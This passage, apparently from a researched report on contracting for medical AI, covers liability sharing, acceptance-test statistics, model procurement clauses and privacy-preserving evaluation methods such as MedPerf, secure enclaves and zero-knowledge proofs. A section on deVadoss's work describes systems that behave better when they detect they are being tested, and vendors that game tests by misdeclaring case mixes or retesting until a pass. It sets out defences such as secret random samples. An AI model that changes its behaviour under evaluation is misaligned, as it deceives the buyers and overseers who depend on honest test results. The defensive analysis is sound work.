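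Much official guidance still relies on clinicians in this way. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents relevant to AI scribes, which draft medical notes from recorded consultations. Only 13 dealt with scribes directly, and these treated the clinician's review of the draft as the central safeguard. But the guidance doesn't specify what support clinicians need to catch invented or missing statements. Atiku recommends defining a reasonable standard of checking and giving clinicians protected time for it. Without such a standard, a court has little basis for deciding whether a doctor who skimmed a note was careless.

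The argument for relying on clinicians is even weaker for a sepsis model, because a nurse can examine a patient and dismiss a false alert but has no alert to review when the model misses a case.

### What companies were negotiating in 2026

The market hasn't settled on one approach, according to *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a guide to negotiating AI contracts by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Contracts for standardised AI products still commonly disclaim responsibility for the output and make customers responsible for how they use it. Customers with more bargaining power increasingly ask for measurable accuracy standards, testing obligations and real remedies. Vendors avoid guaranteeing outcomes and want exceptions for problems caused by the customer's inputs, modifications or misuse.

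The firm recommends giving each risk to the party that controls it. It writes mainly about vendors that use AI to produce work such as code or reports. The vendor would be responsible for meeting the specification and for proper testing, and the customer for its own data, later changes and any use outside the agreed purpose. The vendor would first have to correct ordinary defects, and a general cap would limit its liability for them. Higher caps could apply to particular risks, such as data protection.

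This works well when one side clearly caused the loss. If a customer alters tested code and doesn't test it again, the customer should pay for any resulting losses. It works less well for distribution shift. The Portuguese hospital in the earlier example follows the instructions, and its vendor may have delivered a model that exactly meets the specification. If the model then fails because Portuguese laboratories measure something differently, neither side controlled the cause. Who pays depends on whether the specification covers performance in that hospital, and in a standard contract it probably doesn't.

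Some sellers leave the loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. The Product Liability Directive wouldn't change that, because it doesn't cover lost money.

### How the €800,000 is shared

Suppose the district hospital's contract has three ordinary-looking terms. The vendor's total liability is limited to one year's fees (€50,000). The vendor isn't liable for use outside the documented purpose. The hospital must reimburse (indemnify) the vendor for claims that arise from such use. The table shows what happens under these terms, and what would have happened if the vendor's documents had covered general wards.

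| | Documents cover intensive care only | Documents also cover wards |
|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers from the vendor | Hospital reimburses the vendor €800,000 | Vendor bears €800,000 |
| Patient recovers from the hospital | Hospital bears €800,000 | Hospital bears at least €750,000 |

In the first column, the hospital pays everything, even if the patient sues only the vendor. The ban on contracting out protects the patient, but it doesn't stop the vendor from recovering the money from the hospital. In the second column, the result depends mostly on whom the patient sues.

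National law could change these results. It may let a company that has paid recover a share from another company that was also at fault, and it may let courts refuse to enforce an unfair cap. The Directive gives the hospital little help, because Article 14 lets one liable company pursue another only if both are in the supply chain, and a hospital that merely uses the model is not.

Both companies would no doubt look to their insurers. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product liability, cyber and professional policies match the Directive's wider scope. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), an article for insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave gaps in businesses' cover. The risk is plausible, since a policy written for physical products may not mention software, though brokers have an interest in selling more cover.

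### Guarantees backed by insurers

Liability insurance applies when someone makes a claim against the policyholder. A performance guarantee pays when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, even if the model hasn't harmed anyone. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered insurance for AI performance since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian company that assesses AI models, has also offered it. With an insured guarantee, a vendor can make its customers a promise that it couldn't afford to keep alone.

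The parties have to agree on a metric, the cases they will measure it on, the level that triggers payment and the amount. For the sepsis model, they might agree that the insurer pays if the model catches fewer than 75% of a year's sepsis cases on the wards. They would also need to specify a definition of sepsis, because otherwise the hospital could determine whether it gets paid by choosing which patients count.

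Small numbers cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Suppose the district hospital has 50 sepsis cases in a year.

- If the model's true sensitivity is 80%, there is still a 19% chance that it catches 37 or fewer, and the insurer pays for a model that was good enough.
- If the true sensitivity is 70%, there is a 22% chance that it catches 38 or more, and the hospital gets nothing for a model that was not.

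The parties could measure over several years, which delays the payment, or pool results from similar hospitals, which makes the payment depend less on the hospital's own experience.

An insurer also needs past results to set a price, and it has none for general wards if nobody has run the model there. It could exclude those wards, charge a high premium for them or require a local trial first. A hospital therefore can't count on a guarantee to replace local testing. If an insurer with access to the vendor's results won't cover the wards at a reasonable price, the hospital should ask why before it signs.

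## What evidence could a contract require?

A contract can make payment depend on proof that the model works in the buyer's setting. The district hospital has to negotiate for that proof because neither EU nor US law provides it before purchase. Chang (2026), in *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, argues that many healthcare AI projects fail at the purchasing stage, and lists "unenforceable performance guarantees" among the causes. A promise that a sepsis model is "highly accurate" is hard to enforce because the parties have not agreed on what would count as breaking it.

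### Five parts of a contractual proof

For the sepsis model on general wards, the contract could work as follows.

1. The parties write down the setting in which the model has to work (the declared setting). It covers the wards, the patients, the monitors, the laboratory methods, the definition of sepsis and the cut-off for alerts.
2. The vendor hands over its evidence, including poor results and every failure it knows of.
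3. The hospital runs the model on its own cases. This is an acceptance test, which the model must pass before the hospital has to accept it or pay.
4. The parties fix the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
5. The parties agree on a remedy, such as a refund or a right to leave, in case the model fails.

The second step matters even if the hospital does its own test, because a test shows how often a model is right but not why. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents delivered simulations of physical systems to a buyer. The acceptance test did not distinguish between models that relied on different physical mechanisms, and it even passed one that created energy from nothing. Similarly, a sepsis model that relies on antibiotic orders could pass a test that counts alerts raised after treatment began. If the hospital had a list of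 the model's inputs, it would know to exclude those alerts.

The vendor may not have all the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a bank on a hiring system built around another company's general-purpose model. It reports that a company building on someone else's model can struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor to state what it doesn't know as well as what it does.

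The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement* (2026), a guide for public buyers, treats a contract without performance benchmarks as a red flag. It recommends a short first term, with renewal depending on results. This suits a small hospital, which can let the contract end without suing the vendor or proving that it did anything wrong.

A contract can't change who counts as the provider under the EU AI Act, as *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) points out. It can still divide the work, the information and the losses between the parties.

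### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the hospital also buys a model that copies drug names and doses from referral letters into patients' records. A letter counts as a failure if any drug or dose is wrong or missing. The vendor promises a failure rate below 5%, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that this is true.

The simplest test checks 59 random letters and allows no failures. If the true failure rate is 5%, each letter has a 95% chance of being right, so the chance that all 59 are right is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A model that doesn't meet the promised failure rate will therefore pass less than 5% of the time. With 58 letters the chance would be slightly over 5%, so 59 is the minimum.

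A test can allow some failures if it uses more letters. If p is the true failure rate, n the number of letters and c the number of failures allowed, then:

chance of passing = sum, for k from 0 to c, of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Each test in this table gives a model with a 5% failure rate at most a 5% chance of passing. The tests differ in how likely a good model is to pass.

| Letters tested | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 2% failure rate passes |
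|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% |
| 311 | 9 | 90% |

A vendor whose model fails only 2% of the time has comfortably kept its promise, but it would still have a 70% chance of failing the smallest test. The larger tests protect the hospital equally well and are much fairer to the vendor, so the vendor has a good reason to help pay for the extra letters.

A model with a true failure rate of 4%, just under the promised limit of 5%, would pass even the largest test only about 20% of the time. A vendor should agree to that limit only if it expects a failure rate well below 5%.

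The calculation also assumes that the parties choose the size of the test in advance. Suppose the model fails once in the first 59 letters, and the vendor persuades the hospital to extend the test to 93, where one failure is allowed. If the vendor can always do this, a model that fails 5% of the time has a 7.5% chance of passing.

### Rare outcomes and small groups

Testing gets expensive when the cases that matter are rare. The hospital wants to know what share of septic patients the model catches, but only 2% of its ward patients have sepsis. A year's 2,500 patients therefore include about 50 with sepsis.

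Suppose the vendor says the model catches 80% of cases, and the hospital wants 95% confidence that the true figure is above 70%. With 50 cases, the model has to catch at least 41, and a model that truly catches 80% will pass only 44% of the time. With 200 cases, it has to catch at least 152, and the same model will pass about 93% of the time. But finding 200 cases requires records from about 10,000 patients, which is four years of the hospital's records.

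The same problem arises with small groups. If 1% of referral letters are handwritten, the hospital needs about 5,900 random letters to find 59 handwritten ones. Drawing 59 handwritten letters at random and checking only those is much less work, but the hospital can do this only if its records already show which letters are handwritten.

A test using those 59 letters would also be the harshest version for the vendor. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculated how many cases a fairer test would need. It takes 312 cases from a group to show with 97.5% confidence that the group's failure rate is below 5%, while giving a model with a 2% failure rate an 80% chance of passing. If the group makes up 1% of all cases, that means a random sample of 31,200.

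An overall result can hide a high failure rate in a small group. In one of deVadoss's examples, a model fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases and 2% of the time for everyone else. A test of whether the overall failure rate is below 5%, using 400 random cases, would pass this model 85% of the time and include only about four cases from the group. A contract should therefore name the groups that need their own result, or state that the promise covers only the average.

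### A failure rate for a declared mix of cases

The subgroup calculation is part of a wider proposal by deVadoss, who argues that a claim about an AI system should be a failure rate for a declared mix of cases, with a stated level of confidence and an expiry date. The claim should cover one frozen version of the system, including its settings and tools, and include a fallback plan for what people will do if they have to switch the system off. He writes about a deployer that has to satisfy a regulator, but a vendor that has to satisfy a buyer has much the same incentives.

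The first is to misdescribe the mix of letters. Suppose a model fails on 2% of simple letters and 10% of complicated ones, and the hospital receives equal numbers of each. The true failure rate is 6%. If the vendor declares that 80% of letters are simple, and the parties build the test to match, the expected failure rate is 3.6% and the model will probably pass.

deVadoss's answer is a penalty based on the cases that actually arrive. For each real case, the penalty formula takes the declared share of every type, subtracts 1 for the type that arrived and 0 for the others, squares the results and adds them up. With the false declaration of 80% and 20%, a simple letter scores 0.08 and a complicated one 1.28, an average of 0.68. The honest declaration of 50% and 50% scores 0.50 every time. No other declaration has a lower average, so honesty costs the least.

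But the penalty for a small lie is tiny. Overstating the share of simple letters by 30 points adds 0.18 to the average score, while overstating it by 3 points adds only 0.0018. The smaller lie draws a hundredth of the penalty but may still bring roughly a tenth of the benefit. deVadoss proves that, in general, no finite penalty makes people completely honest, though a larger one reduces how much extra failure they can hide. In his simulations, systems that should have failed passed 46% of the time without a penalty. When the penalty's weight was ten times the value of passing, they passed 0.2% of the time, the same as with honest declarations.

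The second problem is that a system may perform better when it detects that it is being tested. A vendor might also send test cases to a better model than the one its customers normally get. deVadoss proposes a secret random sample of live cases.

1. Before the period starts, an auditor picks the case numbers at random and locks the list in a form that nobody can read or change, such as an encrypted file.
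2. The model handles every case as usual.
3. Afterwards, the auditor opens the list, and an independent reviewer decides whether the model was right in those cases.

Nobody knows which cases are in the secret sample, so nobody can treat them differently. The sample also reflects the real mix of cases, regardless of what mix anyone declared. In deVadoss's calculations, a system with a true failure rate of 6% took a 400-case test with a failure-rate limit of 5%. It passed 74% of the time when it recognised every test case and failed 60% less often on them, but only 0.2% of the time with the secret sample. The method needs live cases, so a hospital would have to use it in a silent trial or after the model is in service.

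The third problem is that a vendor could repeat the test until the model passes. A model with a failure rate of exactly 5% has a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-letter test on a single attempt, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts with fresh letters. One answer is to halve the permitted chance of a wrong pass with each attempt, starting at 2.5%, so that the total never exceeds 5%. A pass would then require 72 letters without a failure on the first attempt, 86 on the second and 99 on the third.

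Halving soon makes the test almost impossible to pass, even for a good model. deVadoss compared it with two alternatives over 24 attempts. One keeps the permitted error at 5% every time. The other, called alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as a budget that shrinks after a failed test and grows after a pass. In each attempt, the system's failure rate was either 2%, which counted as good, or exactly at the 5% limit.

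| Rule for repeated tests | Good versions that passed | Series with at least one wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error | 21% | 1% |
| Keep it at 5% | 94% | 23% |
| Alpha-investing | 92% | 34% |

deVadoss prefers alpha-investing to a constant 5% because it comes with a mathematical limit on wrong passes as a share of all passes. In this simulation, though, the constant 5% did slightly better on both measures. A purchase usually involves only two or three attempts, so halving is a reasonable choice there.

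deVadoss also warns against judging a system only by its failures. If a model starts failing 20% of the time and staff doing the work by hand fail 1% of the time, switching it off prevents 19 failures per 100 tasks. That is worthwhile only if 100 tasks' worth of extra staff time costs less than the harm from 19 failures. A contract that lets the hospital suspend the model should therefore also settle who pays for the extra work.

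All of deVadoss's numbers come from formulas and simulations, and he tested no real AI system. The proofs hold under their assumptions, but two of those would be difficult to meet in a hospital. Someone has to record the real mix of cases, and whoever judges whether the model was right has to be independent of anyone who gains from the result.

### Contracts that weak vendors decline

A well-designed contract can deter vendors with poor models before the hospital tests anything. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, illustrate this with drug trials. In their example, a company pays $10 million for a trial in which 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones win approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it has no reason to run one. If approval is worth $1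 billion, the company gains $40 million on average, so it runs the trial. If 20 ineffective drugs then enter trials for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs won't work.

The rule that follows is simple:

value of passing × chance that a bad product passes ≤ cost of taking the test

Suppose the sepsis vendor must pay €20,000 for the acceptance test and would earn €100,000 from the contract. A vendor whose weak model has a 5% chance of passing would earn €5,000 on average from the contract, and so lose €15,000 after paying for the test. A vendor whose good model has a 90% chance of passing would gain €70,000 on average. The hospital could refund the fee to any vendor whose model passes, because the vendor of the weak model would still lose €14,000 on average.

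If the same test decided a €1 million contract with a whole hospital group, the weak vendor would gain €30,000 on average by bluffing. The hospital would have to raise the fee to at least €50,000 or cut the chance of a wrong pass to 2%. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), the buyer instead offers several combinations of fee and pass mark, and applicants choose one according to how confident they are.

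Bates and colleagues assume that the company knows whether its product works. This is a serious limitation in a new setting, because a vendor that has never tried its model on general wards may sincerely believe it works there. The fee would still give the vendor a reason to look for ward data before it bids. But a fee large enough to deter vendors from bluffing could also deter a small company with a good model and little cash.

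### Paying for measured accuracy

A vendor can also choose how much effort to put into a model, and the buyer can't see that choice. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) consider a hospital that orders a model for deciding which patients to admit. The vendor can save money by having staff label fewer records for training. If the model does badly, the hospital can't tell whether the vendor put in too little effort or had bad luck.

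Suppose the hospital has a budget of €100,000. The vendor can spend €10,000 on data for a model that is right 80% of the time, or €40,000 for one that is right 88% of the time. The hospital tests whichever model it receives on 200 cases.

| How the hospital pays | Vendor's average profit, cheap model | Vendor's average profit, better model |
|---|---|---|
| €100,000 whatever the result | €90,000 | €60,000 |
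| €1,000 for each percentage point of accuracy | €70,000 | €48,000 |
| €100,000 if at least 170 cases are right, otherwise nothing | −€6,000 | €52,000 |

The third contract is the only one that makes the better model more profitable. The cheaper model has about a 4% chance of reaching 170, and the better one about 92%. If the vendor is paid by the percentage point, the better model's eight extra points earn it only €8,000 and cost it €30,000.

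Saig and colleagues prove that this kind of threshold gets the most accuracy from a fixed budget under certain conditions, mainly that a high score becomes more likely as the vendor uses more data and that the benefit of extra data gradually declines. The hospital also needs a rough idea of how accuracy improves with data, or it may set the threshold too high for any vendor to reach.

An all-or-nothing payment gives the buyer a bad incentive too. The hospital saves €100,000 if the model gets 169 cases right instead of 170, so it shouldn't be the only judge of a doubtful case. An independent reviewer protects the vendor, just as a secret sample protects the buyer.

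These contracts assume a single delivery, but many companies now rent language models and can leave at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows how a simple payment rule can then fail. Suppose a customer pays for each success and leaves after the first. The provider gets one payment whichever model it uses, so it may quietly use a cheaper model and let the customer try more often. In one dataset, the better of two models succeeded 61% of the time, against 50% for the other, but cost more than three times as much to run, so the provider would earn more with the worse model.

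A contract that pays only if every task succeeds also stops working if the customer leaves at the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid. Velasevic and colleagues propose payments that rise with the statistical evidence that the provider used the better model, calculated so that the provider has an incentive to use it no matter when the customer leaves. This payment rule would be hard to explain to a purchasing department, but a simpler lesson is that the payment rule has to suit the exit terms.

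### What existing model terms require

The European Commission's 2025 clauses for public bodies buying high-risk AI come closest to the five parts. They define the intended purpose as the use the buyer intends, including its context and conditions, whereas under the AI Act the provider decides the purpose. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against metrics and thresholds that the parties set in advance. If the buyer asks, the supplier must run these tests in the buyer's environment, by default at no extra charge. The supplier must hand over its test reports.

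The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. A supplier that doesn't correct a failing within a reasonable period is in default. But the annex on accuracy contains only a heading and an instruction to describe the required levels. The clauses therefore give a hospital a procedure, but it has to supply the pass mark and the statistics itself.

In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses minor and complains that the official commentary barely explains how to use them in practice. This thin guidance matters most to buyers without technical staff, who are most likely to need a template.

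In the United States, the White House budget office issued two memoranda in 2025. M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, even if they can't see its code, and M-25-22 covers how they buy AI. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have let the government run its own automated tests on the system as deployed, at any time, and keep the test questions secret so that a vendor would find it harder to prepare for them. The government would also have been able to suspend use until the vendor fixed a problem, but the draft set no minimum level of performance.

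After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June. The changes included protection for trade secrets and a chance for vendors to correct a breach before GSA ends the contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final version took effect on 19 October, ahead of formal rulemaking. It still provides for tests run by the buyer and gives buyers access to a replacement model (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). Zava recommends that private companies borrow this structure, though they won't have GSA's bargaining power.

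The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, offers a standard vendor agreement intended to give agencies "more teeth" on AI. It also offers the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, a form on which vendors state what their system is for, which domain it suits and what data they trained it on. The form also calls for performance figures, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Vendors fill it in themselves, and *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is little evidence on how organisations produce and use such documents.

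| | EU clauses (2025) | GSA draft (March 2026) | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | The buyer's intended use and conditions | The system as the government uses it | The domain that the vendor names |
| Test | By the supplier, in the buyer's environment on request | By the government, at any time | By the vendor, which reports its own results |
| Pass mark | Left for the parties to fill in | None | None |
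| If the model does badly | Time to correct it, then default | Government can suspend use | Buyer can decide not to buy |

The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, publishes another set of AI clauses. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists them alongside the EU and GovAI terms and an Australian set. A hospital using any of these templates still has to decide how many missed cases and false alarms its wards can tolerate.

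### An example clause

The main terms for the sepsis model could fit on one page. A lawyer would need to adapt this example to local law.

1. The vendor supplies the model to predict sepsis in adult patients on the hospital's general wards. A schedule lists the wards, monitors, laboratory methods, alert cut-off and definition of sepsis.
2. Before the test, the vendor gives the hospital the results of all its tests of this version, a list of the model's inputs, and every failure and limitation it knows of. It states which tests, if any, took place on general wards.
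3. The hospital runs the model on the records of its 200 most recent ward patients with sepsis and all other ward patients from the same period. An independent clinician, who has not seen the model's alerts, decides any doubtful diagnosis.
4. The model passes if it gives an alert before treatment for at least 152 of the 200 patients, and if at least 12% of the patients it flags have sepsis. A septic patient for whom it produces no score counts as missed.
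5. If the model fails, the hospital may end the contract and owes nothing. The vendor may try again only with the hospital's consent and on patients who were not in the first test.
6. If the vendor has withheld a result that item 2 covers, the hospital may end the contract at any time and recover the fees it has paid. No disclaimer or liability cap in the contract limits this right.
7. The hospital supplies the readings listed in the schedule and tells the vendor before it changes the equipment that produces them.

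A model that catches 80% of septic patients, and whose alerts are correct 14% of the time, would pass about 93% of the time. The contract would also need terms for exchanging the records between the parties and for retesting the model after an update.

Item 5 is strict in practice because the first test uses four years of patients, so the hospital would have to wait a long time for enough new ones. For the second attempt, it could keep some older cases in reserve or accept cases from a similar hospital.

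### Price, refusal and bargaining power

Vendors will charge for the risk of failing. If a vendor with a good model has a 7% chance of failing the 200-case test and would then earn nothing, it needs to charge about 7.5% more to earn the same on average. With the 50-case test, its chance of failing is 56%, and it would have to more than double its price. A small test may therefore cost the hospital more than a large one.

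Some vendors will refuse. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), which draws on surveys and interviews about US defence contracts, found that AI companies regard long and confusing performance specifications as costly and risky. These companies can sell to other customers instead. The Open Contracting Partnership also warns that unrealistic demands can delay or sink a negotiation. Both are good reasons to keep the clause short, with two or three measures, but weaker reasons to omit a pass mark. A hospital whose vendor won't accept a refund clause could still ask for a silent trial and a short first term.

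A district hospital can't negotiate like GSA, but it can join with other buyers. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, vendors were hesitant when the city asked about their products. Other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to start the GovAI Coalition. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that US states adopt standard AI clauses and require vendor fact sheets before they award or renew a contract. Hospitals could similarly agree on a standard acceptance test, so that a vendor would have to negotiate the method only once, though each hospital would still need its own test result.

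### Tasks with no single correct answer

A patient's hospital stay can be summarised well in many ways, so a reviewer can't check a model's summary against a single correct one. The parties can instead agree on a list of serious errors, such as an invented diagnosis, a missing allergy or a wrong dose. Two clinicians then check each summary separately for these errors, and a third settles disagreements.

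If reviewers wrongly mark 2% of good summaries as failures, a perfect model will pass the 59-case test only 30% of the time. The parties can measure the reviewers' error rate by mixing in summaries written by staff, without telling the reviewers which are which. This also shows how often staff make the same errors as the model. If staff summaries fail 6% of the time, a 5% limit requires the model to do better than the people it is helping.

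This approach works less well for a general assistant that staff use for whatever they like. The parties can test the five or six most common tasks and limit the promise to those. For any other task, the hospital would rely on the model without a contractual promise.

### When the problem lies in the buyer's data or workflow

A sepsis vendor can fairly object that it doesn't control the readings its model depends on or whether nurses answer its alerts. That is a good reason to promise accurate alerts rather than fewer deaths, even though the Open Contracting Partnership recommends paying for outcomes. Testing the model on the hospital's own records also reveals many data problems before either side commits.

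The vendor will probably also ask for an exception where the hospital's data are incomplete, and the hospital should check how many patients it would exclude. At Michigan, it would have excluded the 30% of septic patients for whom the new Epic model had no reliable score in time. A model could then pass by catching 80% of the rest, while catching only 56% of all septic patients. Item 4 of the example clause counts patients without a score as missed because the hospital needs to find them too. If the vendor thinks that is unfair, the parties can agree on a lower pass mark, so that the hospital still knows what share of all septic patients the model must catch.

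## How can the parties share data and access for a local test?

A local test needs both the developer's model and the hospital's records, and each side has reasons not to share. The developer fears that someone will copy the weights. Privacy law limits what the hospital can hand over, and *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) lists other deterrents: liability if someone steals the data, public distrust, and the cost of preparing records. The EU AI Act gives deployers no right to access the model for testing, so the two sides have to settle these matters by contract.

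| Arrangement | Who else sees the records | Who else sees the weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital sends labelled cases to the developer | Developer | Nobody | Privacy agreement, removing identifiers |
| Developer installs the model in the hospital's systems | Nobody, unless the developer's staff log in | Hospital, unless the developer locks the files | Hospital's technical staff |
| Third party holds both | Third party | Third party | Fees and two sets of agreements |
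| Model travels to many hospitals | Nobody | Every hospital, unless the developer locks the files | Setup and support at each site |
| Secure hardware runs the test | Nobody | Nobody | Legal work and code review |
| Developer supplies a cryptographic proof | Developer, in the usual design | Nobody | Computing time |

### Sending the records, installing the model or using a third party

The hospital can send labelled cases to the developer, which is easy to arrange but gives the weakest proof. The developer then has both the model and the answers, so the hospital can't tell whether the developer ran the test once or adjusted the cut-off until the result looked good.

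The hospital can fix much of this by withholding the diagnoses. It sends the records, the developer returns a prediction for each patient, and the hospital scores the predictions. It should end each record before the first antibiotic order, because that order would reveal the diagnosis. A hospital that tests a language model over the internet is in a similar position, because it sends its records to whoever runs the model.

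Installing the model in the hospital's own systems gives better evidence because the hospital can run a silent trial on live readings and examine every missed case. But the developer takes the larger risk, and a small hospital may lack the staff to install and secure the software.

A third party, such as a university, can hold both the model and the records. This makes the result more independent, but it creates another copy of the records. The third party also usually tests the model away from the hospital's live data feed, so it would not notice a fault in that feed.

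### MedPerf: sending the model to many hospitals

MedPerf is an open platform for testing medical AI at several hospitals without pooling their records. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, runs it.

1. A committee defines the medical task, the patients, the rules for labelling cases and the metrics.
2. Each hospital labels its cases and runs a program that puts them into a common format and checks them.
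3. Each developer packages its model so that it will run on different hospitals' computers.
4. Each hospital downloads the models and runs them on its own cases. Another program compares the predictions with the correct answers.
5. The hospital reviews the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The platform's main use so far has been a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Each model's score was the overlap between its outline and a reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match. The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions but failed badly on some patients, including some at institutions that had supplied training data.

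The best models scored about the same within any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. A buyer choosing among good models may therefore learn more from testing them on its own patients than from a leaderboard.

Setting up the software was a bigger difficulty than computing time. Setup took several weeks, with organisers solving problems by email and video call, and five institutions could still run only some of the models. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one graphics processor, or about 75 seconds per model for each patient.

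An organiser later inspected the reference outlines used as correct answers for 1,201 patients and found major errors in 125 (10.4%), including empty outlines and duplicate scans. Excluding these cases did not change the results significantly, but the organiser could find them only because 16 institutions were able to share the records afterwards. When a hospital shares only scores, nobody outside can check its reference outlines for errors. Zenk and colleagues also had too little information about patients and scanners to explain many of the failures.

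They sorted the cases by how well a leading model agreed with the reference, and the bottom fifth contained 54.4% of the major labelling errors. A hospital could choose which diagnoses to recheck in the same way, but it shouldn't use the model it is testing, because correcting only the labels that model disagrees with would inflate its score.

MedPerf suits a group of hospitals better than a single buyer that needs results quickly. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that each benchmark needs administrative approval. For a follow-up brain tumour study, MLCommons has connected the platform to software that trains models across hospitals. Hospitals that use it for both training and testing have to keep the two sets of patients separate.

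The 2023 version protected patients' records much better than developers' models, since each hospital received a copy of the model. In August 2026, MLCommons and Google Cloud launched a version that hides both the records and the model, according to *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell reports that one model was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another, but doesn't say how many patients each figure is based on. The new version runs on Google's machines, so the hospital has to let encrypted records leave its building.

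### Secure hardware

The new version of MedPerf relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory while working on it, so even the company that owns the computer can't read the data. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, so outsiders can check what will happen to their data before they send any.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test in which neither side sees the other's material.

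1. The developer prepares its weights and code, and the evaluator prepares its test cases and scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the secure machine. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both check the machine's signed fingerprint.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
5. Each uploads its material and can hide trade secrets in its code. The hidden parts can use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
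6. Each reviews and approves what it can see of the other's code.
7. The machine runs the test and sends the result to one or both parties, as they agreed.

In 2026 Google DeepMind let AVERI, a non-profit AI auditor, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model in this way. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators didn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind didn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, which makes the PySyft software, had run a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, but that trial used only a public model and public data. Trask and colleagues don't report Gemini's scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure.

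The cost of secure hardware has dropped sharply. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), processing 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) cost $5.80 in an enclave without a graphics processor, $2.61 on a comparable ordinary machine and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, which is the usual way to run a language model. It also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers tested a compressed version, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge benchmark, compared with 58.9% for the full version. Trask and colleagues used a graphics processor with its own enclave and put the extra computing at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacles.

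The parties still have to trust that the chip maker and the cloud company won't work together against a user, because the protection fails if they do. In the pilot, some of the model's code stayed hidden and did not go through the check in step 5, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google also supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the machine's signature. A hospital would do better to rent the machine from a company with no stake in the model.

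Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on hardware from different makers, so that people can choose which result to trust. But every extra machine holds the records and the weights, so a flaw in any one machine could expose both.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof confirms a calculation's stated result without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to test scores.

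1. The developer converts its model into a series of arithmetic steps that a proof can check, and publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. It runs the model on the test cases.
3. For each prediction, it produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint made it.
4. It combines the proofs into a certificate of the overall score, which anyone can check.
5. A customer who later doubts a prediction can ask the developer to prove that it came from the same model.

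The time needed for a proof depends heavily on the size of the model. A proof took 3.1 seconds for an image model with about 20,000 weights and 46 minutes for a tiny language model with 250,000. One computer could prove 10,000 predictions from the image model in under nine hours, but would need about 322 days to prove 10,000 tokens from the language model.

Newer methods are much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that *zkLLM*, a system from 2024, needs 388 seconds for a language model with seven billion weights. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs include some of the model's weights, which a vendor may not accept. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, counting only the main operations.

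Liang and colleagues also require the developer to commit to its weights, by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them, before the auditor chooses the test cases, so the developer can't tailor the model to those cases. A hospital can do the same without advanced cryptography by requiring the vendor to deposit a fingerprint of the model file before anyone selects the test patients.

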